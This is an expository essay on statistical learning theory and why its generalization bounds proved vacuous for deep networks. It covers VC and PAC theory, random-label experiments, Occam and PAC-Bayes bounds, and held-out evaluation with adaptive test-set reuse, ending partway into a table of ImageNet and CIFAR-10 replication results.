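# Learning-theory concepts that outlasted learning-theory bounds

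## What statistical learning theory set out to guarantee

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to a sample also works on new data from the same source. It is best known for generalization bounds, theorems that limit, with a stated probability, how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. For deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, most of these limits came out above 100% error, which is useless because any model satisfies such a limit. Yet researchers still keep test data apart, worry about overfitting, and argue in terms of inductive bias, margins and the no-free-lunch theorem.

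### The setting

The theory began in Russia in the 1960s but became widely popular only in the 1990s, when the support vector machine, a classifier with roots in the theory, became a standard tool. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, who recount this history in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), add that the theory had a philosophical aim as well as practical ones, which was to work out what justifies drawing conclusions from empirical data.

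For a program that sorts small colour photographs into "cat" and "no cat", the theory assumes that every labelled photograph comes from a data distribution, a fixed but unknown probability distribution. It also assumes independent sampling, meaning that no draw influences another. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and some of the labels may be wrong. Independence is the stronger assumption, and it can fail. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of all compounds.

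A loss function scores each prediction, here 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk, or test error, is its expected loss on a new photograph from the distribution. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk, or training error, which is the average loss on the n photographs used to fit the model. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good model, since a program that answers "no cat" to every photograph has almost no gap but misses every cat.

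The last ingredient is the hypothesis class H, the set of all models the learning method could output. For a neural network of a given design, H contains one model for each possible setting of the weights, the network's adjustable numbers.

### From one model to a whole class

Suppose first that someone writes down a single model before seeing any photographs. Its training error is then an ordinary average of n independent zeros and ones, and its test error is the true mean behind that average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that the two lie more than ε apart:

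P( |test error − training error| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 50,000 photographs and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2e⁻¹⁰, or less than one in ten thousand. This strong guarantee is why a held-out test set works.

A learner, though, chooses its model after seeing the photographs, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to that model. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show this with a classifier that only memorizes. In the cat example, it would be a lookup table that returns the recorded label for each training photograph and "no cat" for every other picture. Its training error is zero, but if half of all photographs show cats, its test error is one half, no better than a coin toss.

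The same problem can arise without deliberate memorizing. A program that guesses at random has about one chance in a million of labelling 20 photographs correctly. But among a million independent guessers, at least one is more likely than not to get all 20 right, and a learner that selects for low training error will pick one that did.

The theory's remedy is to demand more than the user strictly needs. Training and test error must be close for every model in the class at once, a property with the name uniform convergence. If they are close for every model, they are close for the one the learner picks, whatever its method of picking. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, get there for a finite class in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample for each model separately. The union bound then supplies the rest: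 the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With |H| models in the class,

P( some model in H has a gap larger than ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

Now call the acceptable chance of failure δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

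The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, a term that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes to searching over the class. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, going from a single model to a million raises the bound only from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022), lecture notes from a deep learning course at NYU Tandon, interprets the logarithm as the number of bits needed to specify one model in the class, up to a constant factor.

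Uniform convergence also justifies the most obvious way to learn, which is to choose the model with the lowest training error. Suppose every model in the class has training and test errors within ε/2 of each other. The chosen model's test error is then at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the model with the lowest test error, and that model's training error is at most ε/2 above its test error. So the chosen model's test error is within ε of the lowest in the class. This was an achievement because it turned a plausible practice into a theorem that specifies a sufficient sample size.

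### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting models has two defects. Many classes are infinite, and the count then gives no bound. The union bound also adds each model's chance of failure as though the models failed on different samples, but two networks that differ only in the ninth decimal of one weight will fail on practically the same samples.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed both defects in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, and the 1971 paper supplied the proofs. They posed the problem in pure probability, asking when the observed frequencies of all the events in a class approach their probabilities together. Applied to learning, each event is that a particular model mislabels the photograph. The event's frequency in the sample is the model's training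 error, and its probability is the test error.

Their proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n photographs. If some model's training error is far from its test error, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples are also well apart, so it is enough to compare the two samples. Even an infinite class can label 2n photographs in only finitely many ways, and models that give the same labels count as one. If m(2n) is the largest number of labelings the class can produce on any 2n photographs, the chance that some model's training and test errors differ by more than ε is at most 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8).

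The bound's usefulness depends on how fast m grows, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis found only two possibilities. Either for every r there is some set of r photographs on which the class can produce all 2ʳ patterns, or m grows no faster than a power of r. In the first case, m grows exponentially and the bound is useless. In the second, the bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

A class of models shatters a set of points if its models can label the set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "cat if the picture's average brightness exceeds a", one for each number a. These rules can label any single picture either way, but none of them can label a dark picture a cat and a brighter one not a cat, so the VC dimension is 1. For rules that draw a flat boundary through a space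 with k coordinates, it is k + 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

In the bound, d takes over the work of ln|H|. For samples that are large compared with d, the logarithm of m(2n) is at most d·ln(2en/d), and the 1971 inequality becomes

gap ≤ √( 8·(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

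The formula has no term for the data distribution or the training procedure. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this both a strength and a weakness. The bound holds for every distribution, including unusual ones that never arise in practice, and it is often loose for that reason.

### What PAC learning asks for

The other founding text, Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), came from computer science and took as its model computability theory, which had made precise what machines can and cannot compute. Valiant wanted a theory of learning to do the same for what they can and cannot learn. The resulting framework is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

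A class of rules is PAC learnable if, for any error tolerance and any accepted risk of failure, some algorithm given enough examples returns a model within that tolerance, except with that risk of failure. For a given tolerance and risk, the same number of examples must be enough for every data distribution and every true rule in the class. Valiant also required the algorithm to finish in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps, a condition that many later treatments set aside to study the data requirement alone. The original version also assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right. A later version, "agnostic" PAC learning, drops this assumption and requires only that the learner come close to the best model in the class.

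Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) connected the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proving that, leaving computing time aside, a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In their first example, a learner must work out what "medium build" means from men's heights and weights. The true rule is a rectangle, with height and weight each between two limits, and the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. They show that (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples suffice. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, this comes to 176 men, however heights and weights are distributed in the population. Their general formula, which uses only the fact that rectangles have VC dimension 4, gives about 2,250, which is still a sample that a researcher could collect.

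### A bound of 4.7

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that every neural network in actual use belongs to a finite class, because computers store weights with limited precision and each weight can take only finitely many values. The class would be infinite if the weights could be any real numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call treating a class as finite for this reason the "discretization trick" and recommend it for rough estimates.

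A cat classifier with 100,000 parameters is tiny by present standards. At 32 bits per parameter, it takes 3.2 million bits to write down, so the class of such models holds at most 2 to the power 3,200,000 models, and ln|H| is about 2.2 million. The table gives the finite-class bound for this network and for some smaller classes, all with 50,000 training photographs and 95% confidence.

| Class of models | ln\|H\| | Bound on the gap |
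|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.006 |
| A million models | 14 | 0.013 |
| 44 parameters at 32 bits | 976 | 0.10 |
| 3,073 parameters at 32 bits | 68,000 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 parameters at 32 bits | 2.2 million | 4.7 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that the network's test error will be at most 4.7 above its training error is true but rules out nothing. Such a bound is called vacuous. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) illustrates the term with a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. In the cat example, the bound passes 1 at about 4,500 parameters. Lowering it to 0.1 for the full network would take about 111 million photographs, over 2,000 times as many as the example has.

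Adjusting the details does not help much. Accepting less confidence barely changes the bound, because the confidence term, ln(2/δ), is only 3.7, while the term for the size of the class is 2.2 million. Storing the weights at 16 bits lowers the bound to 3.3, which is still vacuous. It also shows that the bound depends on how the machine represents numbers, an awkward feature that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concede.

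The VC dimension removes that dependence, but the bound is still too large. The simplest reasonable classifier for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels is a flat boundary in the space of their 3,072 colour values, and its VC dimension is 3,073. With 50,000 photographs, the 1971 inequality then gives a bound of about 1.5, which is worse than the 0.83 from plain counting and already vacuous for a model with no hidden layers. Later proofs improve the constants but cannot change the scale of the bound, because the theory includes matching lower bounds. For some distribution, learning requires as many examples as the VC dimension indicates, up to a constant factor.

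For this reason *VC Theory Overview*, an introduction for readers interested in AI alignment, rejects the common remark that the theory does not apply to neural networks. The theory does apply, and the huge sample is necessary for some labelling rule that the network could express. The theorems do not settle whether photographs of cats resemble that worst case, and later experiments on deep networks made the question hard to avoid. One response was to stop treating all models in the class alike. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, favours bounds that weight each model by how plausible it was before the data came in, so that a vast class does little to loosen the bound if training ends at one of its more plausible members. A vacuous bound is no evidence that a network will do badly. The cat classifier with a bound of 4.7 may have a test error of 3% or 50%,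 and the bound holds in both cases.

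## How the guarantees failed for deep networks

Although the bound for everything a network could express was vacuous, theorists could still hope that training reached only a small, well-behaved part of the hypothesis class, and that a bound for that part might be low enough to use. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ruled out the simplest version of this idea with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

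### Random labels

They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again, with the same method and settings. Training did not stall, even though random labels have no connection with the pictures for a network to learn. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the photographs, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

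| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

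With ten categories, random guessing gets 10% right, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing that helped them classify new images. Yet they fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, even though nobody had tuned its settings for them. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

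Regularization did not account for the difference. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, a modest gain for a network that already generalized without them. On ImageNet, the network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with regularization. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorize any labels for n examples with d coordinates each. For 50,000 photographs with 3,072 colour values each, that is 103,072 weights, about as many as in the cat classifier with the bound of 4.7.

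### Which bounds this rules out

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm and the unlabelled photographs has the same value for true labels as for random ones. The gap on random labels was about 90 points, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least that large on the true labels too, where Inception's gap was 14 points.

This argument defeats guarantees based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a class can match random labels on the given inputs, so it is close to its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss, and it is a property of the algorithm regardless of the labels.

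Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why considering only the models that training can reach does not restore the guarantees. If that smaller class were simple, the training error on random labels would have to be high, but it was close to zero. They also stress that the experiment does not refute any theorem, since a network can do well without a guarantee.

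The experiment did not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced. Such a bound can be small for a network trained on true labels and large for one trained on random labels. Over the next three years, theorists produced many such bounds, most based on the size of the final weights or on how far the weights had moved during training.

### Bounds that grow with more data

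In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter described what theorists wanted from these newer bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. A bound should be small, vary with the network's width and depth as the real error does, apply to the network as trained, and rise with the share of random labels. No known bound did all of this. Nagarajan and Kolter also wanted a bound to shrink at about the same rate as the actual error as the training set grows, a requirement that others had largely overlooked.

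In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The weights were updated after every example, and training stopped once the network classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. Two leading bounds, which combine the margin with norms of the weights, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, increasing the training set from 128 to 32,768 examples divides the test error by about 11 and multiplies the bounds by more than 40.

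The bounds have √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples, but their numerators grew faster than √m. With more examples to fit, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the product of the layers' norms grew roughly in proportion to m. Older bounds based on counting parameters do fall with more data. The newer bounds' behavior depends on the training settings, and it improved when each update used a larger batch of examples. Still, a bound that gets worse with more data in an ordinary training run is a poor explanation of why more data helps.

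### A problem where uniform convergence cannot work

Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the failure of these guarantees to uniform convergence itself, and constructed a problem in which every uniform convergence bound fails. Each input has two blocks of coordinates. The short signal block is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The much longer noise block has D coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 32/D.

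The classifier is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and its answer is the sign of the score. All weights start at zero. One step of gradient descent then adds y times the input for every training example. On the signal block, the weights add up to 2mu. On the noise block, they are the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This classifier gets new examples right for a simple reason, and it also carries a copy of its training noise:

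- On a new example, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, this is about 1, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.
- On a training example, the noise vector meets its own copy in the weights, which adds its squared length, about 32, times the label. The score is about 36y, and the training error is zero.
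- Now reverse the sign of every noise block in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone. The score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. If δ is at most a quarter, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. At least one of these training sets produces a classifier with a test error below some tiny ε and an error of 100% on the reversed set. The bound must also hold for that classifier on the reversed set, so it is at least 1 − ε.

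The result holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that this algorithm produces on the remaining training sets, and all of these classifiers have test error below ε. Zhang and colleagues had left open the possibility of bounds tailored to the algorithm and the data, but here even the most closely tailored bound possible is vacuous.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network trained in the usual way. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 points to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the nearest spot on the other sphere and switched its label. The new set again had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Pictures show that the shape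 of the decision boundary causes these errors. The boundary runs between the spheres near a typical new point, but near a training point it bulges far enough to take in the neighbouring patch of the wrong sphere.

### The scope of the theorem

The proof concerns a few constructed problems. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale and irregular on a small one, and the spheres are suggestive evidence for this. They also say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Their argument needs two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, because the sample error is too high on the reversed set. Users only care about how far test error can exceed training error. However, Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists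 usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in the same settings.

A defender of uniform convergence can reply by deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier. The trimmed classifier has only a handful of weights, so uniform convergence gives it a good bound. The full classifier labels a new example differently only when noise outweighs signal, which the calculation above shows is rare, so its test error must be small too. Nagarajan and Kolter accept the bound on the trimmed classifier but object, correctly, that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the full one, which is why the defender needs the extra step about noise. However, that step was easy here because the distribution of the noise was known, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

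### The Occam bound

Some researchers say these two papers ended deep learning theory, or at least its attempts to explain trained networks with generalization bounds. Wilson thinks the supposed crisis comes from a poor choice of bound. He claims that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization "and it never did", because suitable bounds had existed for decades, although textbooks covered them too little.

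The finite-class bound in the previous section gave every model the same share of the accepted risk δ. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing any data, assign each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and let model h have a share P(h)·δ. For any one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that test error exceeds training error by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to P(h)·δ and solve for t. The union bound adds up the shares, which come to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

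test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Equal weights of 1/|H| give the old ln|H| term. With unequal weights, the bound depends on the weight of the model that training arrived at instead of the size of the class. The bound is valid for any prior P fixed before the data is seen, though a badly chosen P makes it loose.

File sizes can serve as a prior. If a fixed compression scheme stores each model h in b bits, and no stored file is the beginning of another, then the weights P(h) = 2^−b add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is b·ln 2. For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples, with δ = 0.05, the fraction under the root is (6,931 + 3)/2,000,000, and its square root is 0.059. Test error is then at most about 6 percentage points above training error, however many parameters the model had before compression. This is the Occam bound,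 named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

The bound is informative only if the penalty is below 1, which requires compressing the model to fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. The cat classifier, trained on 50,000 photographs, would have to shrink from 3.2 million bits to about 144,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points would require shrinking it to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

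PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a distribution Q over models, from which the user draws one at random. In the usual form, the penalty is

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2n )

where KL(Q‖P), the relative entropy, measures how far Q departs from the prior P. This helps when many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. Nobody then needs to record which of them was drawn, and the penalty is smaller by the bits saved.

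### Does it explain deep learning?

Zhang and colleagues later proposed testing any measure of generalization by whether it differs between true and random labels. Wilson replies that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds pass this test. A model that reproduces random labels in ten categories has to store them, which takes about 3.3 bits per example. That exceeds the limit of 2.9 bits, so the bound for such a model is vacuous, as it should be. Wilson adds that trained networks compress well and that larger ones often compress better, so these bounds can improve as a network grows.

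The same arithmetic gives a loose bound when a network memorizes noise. Suppose each label in a two-category problem has a 10% chance of being wrong and a network fits them all, including the wrong ones. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the Occam penalty is at least 40 percentage points, no matter how large the training set is. The network's actual test error may be far lower. Nagarajan and Kolter's result also applies here, because they extended it to bounds that give each model its own value. The low bounds are for models from which the memorized noise has been removed, which is one reason so many of them apply to compressed networks.

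Sterkenburg and colleagues object on different grounds. An Occam bound is low only if some model that fits the data is also short under the chosen prior. Whether such a model exists depends on the learning problem, so they argue that the explanation rests on an assumption about the world that is not part of the theorem. They also point out that a model's length depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson answers that a program translating between two languages is typically no more than kilobytes long, which is negligible beside a large dataset. This argument is weaker for smaller datasets. One extra kilobyte, taken as 8,000 bits, produces a penalty of 5 percentage points by itself with a million examples and 24 with 50,000.

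On the evidence so far, Wilson is right that Zhang and colleagues refuted a family of bounds, not the idea of bounding generalization. But an Occam bound certifies a network only after it has turned out to be compressible, and does not explain why training on photographs produces compressible networks.

### Bounds below 100%

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks on MNIST, but got vacuous ones when the labels were random. Their bounds apply to a randomized network, which draws its weights from a distribution, and were obtained only after further optimization to tighten them. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound for CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset. Wilson cites their guarantee that a compressed network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

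Language models posed a further problem because Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the next word, has none. Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction, and they derived bounds for heavily compressed models. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), compression on that scale makes the language model substantially worse, so the guarantee is for a model that few people would choose to use. Wilson mentions later bounds that avoid this kind of compression and apply to models with billions of parameters. Either way, a developer can measure the original model's loss directly on text kept out of training.

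Another way to get a short description is to keep the network fixed and bound only what was added to it. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) bounded the error of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, for detecting hate speech in online comments. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. Ordinary sentences are probable, so they have a low penalty. The prior improved when the model was first given a note saying that the text to follow would be a prompt for hate speech detection. The four-word prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound. The researchers describe the result as "not necessarily low enough to be useful" and call it a promising step.

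Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a training method in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running its code. They first trained a language model with 4 billion parameters in the normal way. They then taught a copy of the base model to imitate the trained model, changing only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values. The changes take roughly 9,200 bits to describe, close to the figure in the worked example above, and the training sets held between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems. The base model adds nothing to the penalty because it was fixed beforehand, though it must also be independent of the training problems, which is hard to check when the problems are public. The compressed copy kept 84 to 97% of the normally trained model's accuracy, and in every domain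 its guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derived a bound for a surrogate of an unmodified language model. In the surrogate, the activations of one layer pass through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs them from a few features in a large dictionary. The penalty depends on how many features the data activate, about 10,000, and a further term accounts for the difference in loss between the surrogate and the original. They tested this on two fairly small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B.

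A much simpler alternative to all these bounds is to test the model on held-out examples, which played no part in choosing it. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, without the description-length term, as Zhu and colleagues prove for their own setting. The table compares the bounds with the margin of error that such a held-out set would give, at 90% confidence for the prompt and 95% for the rest.

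| Object bounded | Bound | Held-out alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed CIFAR-10 network | Error at most 16.6% | 10,000 photographs: 1.2 points |
| One prompt (Madras and colleagues) | Error at most 46.8%; measured test error 11.2% | 160 comments: 8.5 points |
| Compressed changes to a language model (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy at least the measured value minus 6 to 11 points | 4,096 problems: 1.9 points |
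| Language model via a surrogate (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | Better than random guessing from about 50,000 samples | 50,000 samples: 0.5% of the range of the loss |

The held-out set gives the tighter figure in every row, and that figure applies to the full model as well as to a compressed or surrogate version. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the frozen model would be tighter than theirs, but they defend their bound because it links generalization to the structure of the model's internal representations.

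A held-out set uses up examples, which matters when there are only a few hundred. A bound can be computed from the training data instead, and it can also guide the search for a model. Madras and colleagues found that prompts chosen to minimize a bound with an informative prior had test errors of 10.4% and 11.2%, compared with 14.1% for a prompt chosen for training accuracy alone. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the improvement may be due to chance.

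## Held-out evaluation

Testing a model on held-out examples gives a tighter estimate of its error than any of the recent bounds for deep networks. The guarantee behind this estimate applies unchanged to deep networks because it makes no assumptions about the model.

### A hypothesis class with one member

When training ends, the model is fixed. If the test examples had no influence on it, then as far as they are concerned the hypothesis class contains a single model, and the term for the size of the class, ln|H|, is zero. What remains of the finite-class bound limits the distance between the model's true error and its average error on the n test examples:

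distance ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.4 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for the small cat classifier, whose training-set bound was 4.7, and for a language model with a trillion parameters.

Testing more models widens the margin of error only a little, as long as all of them existed before anyone saw a score. For k models, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ), which gives a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The guarantee holds for all the models at once, so it covers the one that scores best.

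Held-out evaluation became a habit for practical as well as theoretical reasons. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, date the use of shared datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to a funding problem. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had paid for ambitious AI projects that missed their goals, and needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete task, public training data, and scoring on data that competitors had not seen. Modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard. The resulting norm, which Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, is that a new method gains acceptance mainly by beating the best earlier score.

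This rule gives every research group a reason to use the same test set repeatedly, although textbooks tell them to use it once. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score measures expected error only if the test data are independent of the models, drawn independently from a single distribution, and numerous enough. The data can lose their independence from the models when developers reuse them, choosing models with the help of earlier scores, or when test questions or answers leak into the training data. A test that meets all three conditions can still mislead if its examples differ from the cases in which people will use the model. The mathematical theory of reuse is called adaptive data analysis.

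### Fitting a test set through its scores

If a team designs each model in response to the previous model's test score, every model after the first depends on the test set. After 1,000 rounds, a union bound over the 1,000 submitted models no longer applies, because the list was not fixed in advance. Other scores would have led to other models, and a valid union bound has to count those too.

An attack from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) shows how much damage the scores alone can do. Take a hidden test set of 10,000 photographs, half of them of cats, and an attacker who never looks at a picture:

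1. The attacker submits 1,000 rules that answer "cat" or "no cat" at random. Their scores scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Whenever a rule scores below 50%, the attacker reverses all its answers. The average score of the 1,000 rules is now about 50.4%.
3. For each photograph, the attacker takes a majority vote of the rules. Every vote leans very slightly towards the correct label, and across 1,000 votes these slight leanings add up.

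The combined rule scores about 60% on the test set but is right only half the time on new photographs. This 10-point gap exceeds the 2.3 points that the bound allows for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Picking the best of the random rules would have given a test score of about 51.6%. With 10,000 random rules instead of 1,000, the combined rule scores about 79% on the test set.

After k submissions to a test set of n examples, the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. The attack needs only one adaptive step, the final vote, and it works even when the test set is secret, since the attacker sees only scores.

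### The reusable holdout

One defence is to limit what each answer reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It stands between the analyst and the held-out data, and it also has access to the training data. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
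2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it reports the training figure. The analyst learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm reports the held-out figure with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm works well against the attack above. A random rule scores about 50% on both sets, so the algorithm keeps reporting training scores, and a majority vote based on those scores fits the training set, not the held-out set.

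The proof relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. An algorithm has this property if replacing any one example barely changes the probabilities of its possible answers. An analyst who sees only such answers cannot learn much about individual held-out examples, so cannot fit them closely. The required size of the held-out set depends mainly on how often the training figure is wrong, and only logarithmically on the total number of questions.

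An analyst who wants an accurate answer to every adaptive question needs a larger test set. For a fixed accuracy, the best possible mechanism needs a test set that grows like √k, where k is the number of questions, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) recount in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. Reporting exact scores requires a test set that grows in proportion to k. For a million questions, the best mechanism therefore needs a constant multiple of 1,000 examples, while exact scores require a constant multiple of a million.

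### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission. It only has to track the best one so far. Their method, the Ladder, uses a fixed step size η, such as one percentage point:

1. It computes the new model's error on the hidden test set.
2. If this error is lower than the current record by more than η, it rounds the error to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record.
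3. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the model did not clearly improve on it.

An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times. A competition's whole history can therefore be described by a short list of the record-setting submissions and their rounded scores, with each entry taking on the order of log(k/η) bits. A union bound over all such histories gives an error of about √( log(k/η) / (ηn) ), and rounding adds up to η. A smaller η makes rounding more precise but allows more histories. Choosing η to balance these two errors gives a total error of around (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k.

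Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter version that returns a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". The first submission always sets a record, so if a developer makes at most k submissions, there are at most C(k − 1, j − 1) histories in which the latest record is the j-th. With 50 submissions, seven records and 5,000 test examples, their bound is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the last. With 1,000 submissions, ten records and 10,000 examples, the bound is 5.3 points, about half the gap that the majority-vote attack produces with exact scores.

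### What ordinary reuse did

Most researchers kept reusing test sets without either safeguard. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list well-known cases. The published code for several image models reports results on the same data used to choose the best version, and the developers of the language model BERT did the same on some standard language tasks. If the worst case were typical, a decade of reported progress on such benchmarks might not be real.

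Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers took the place of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and hired online workers to check them using the original instructions. They then ran a wide range of published models on the old and new sets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of these models.

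| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early convolutional network | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original set | 82.9 | 72.2 |
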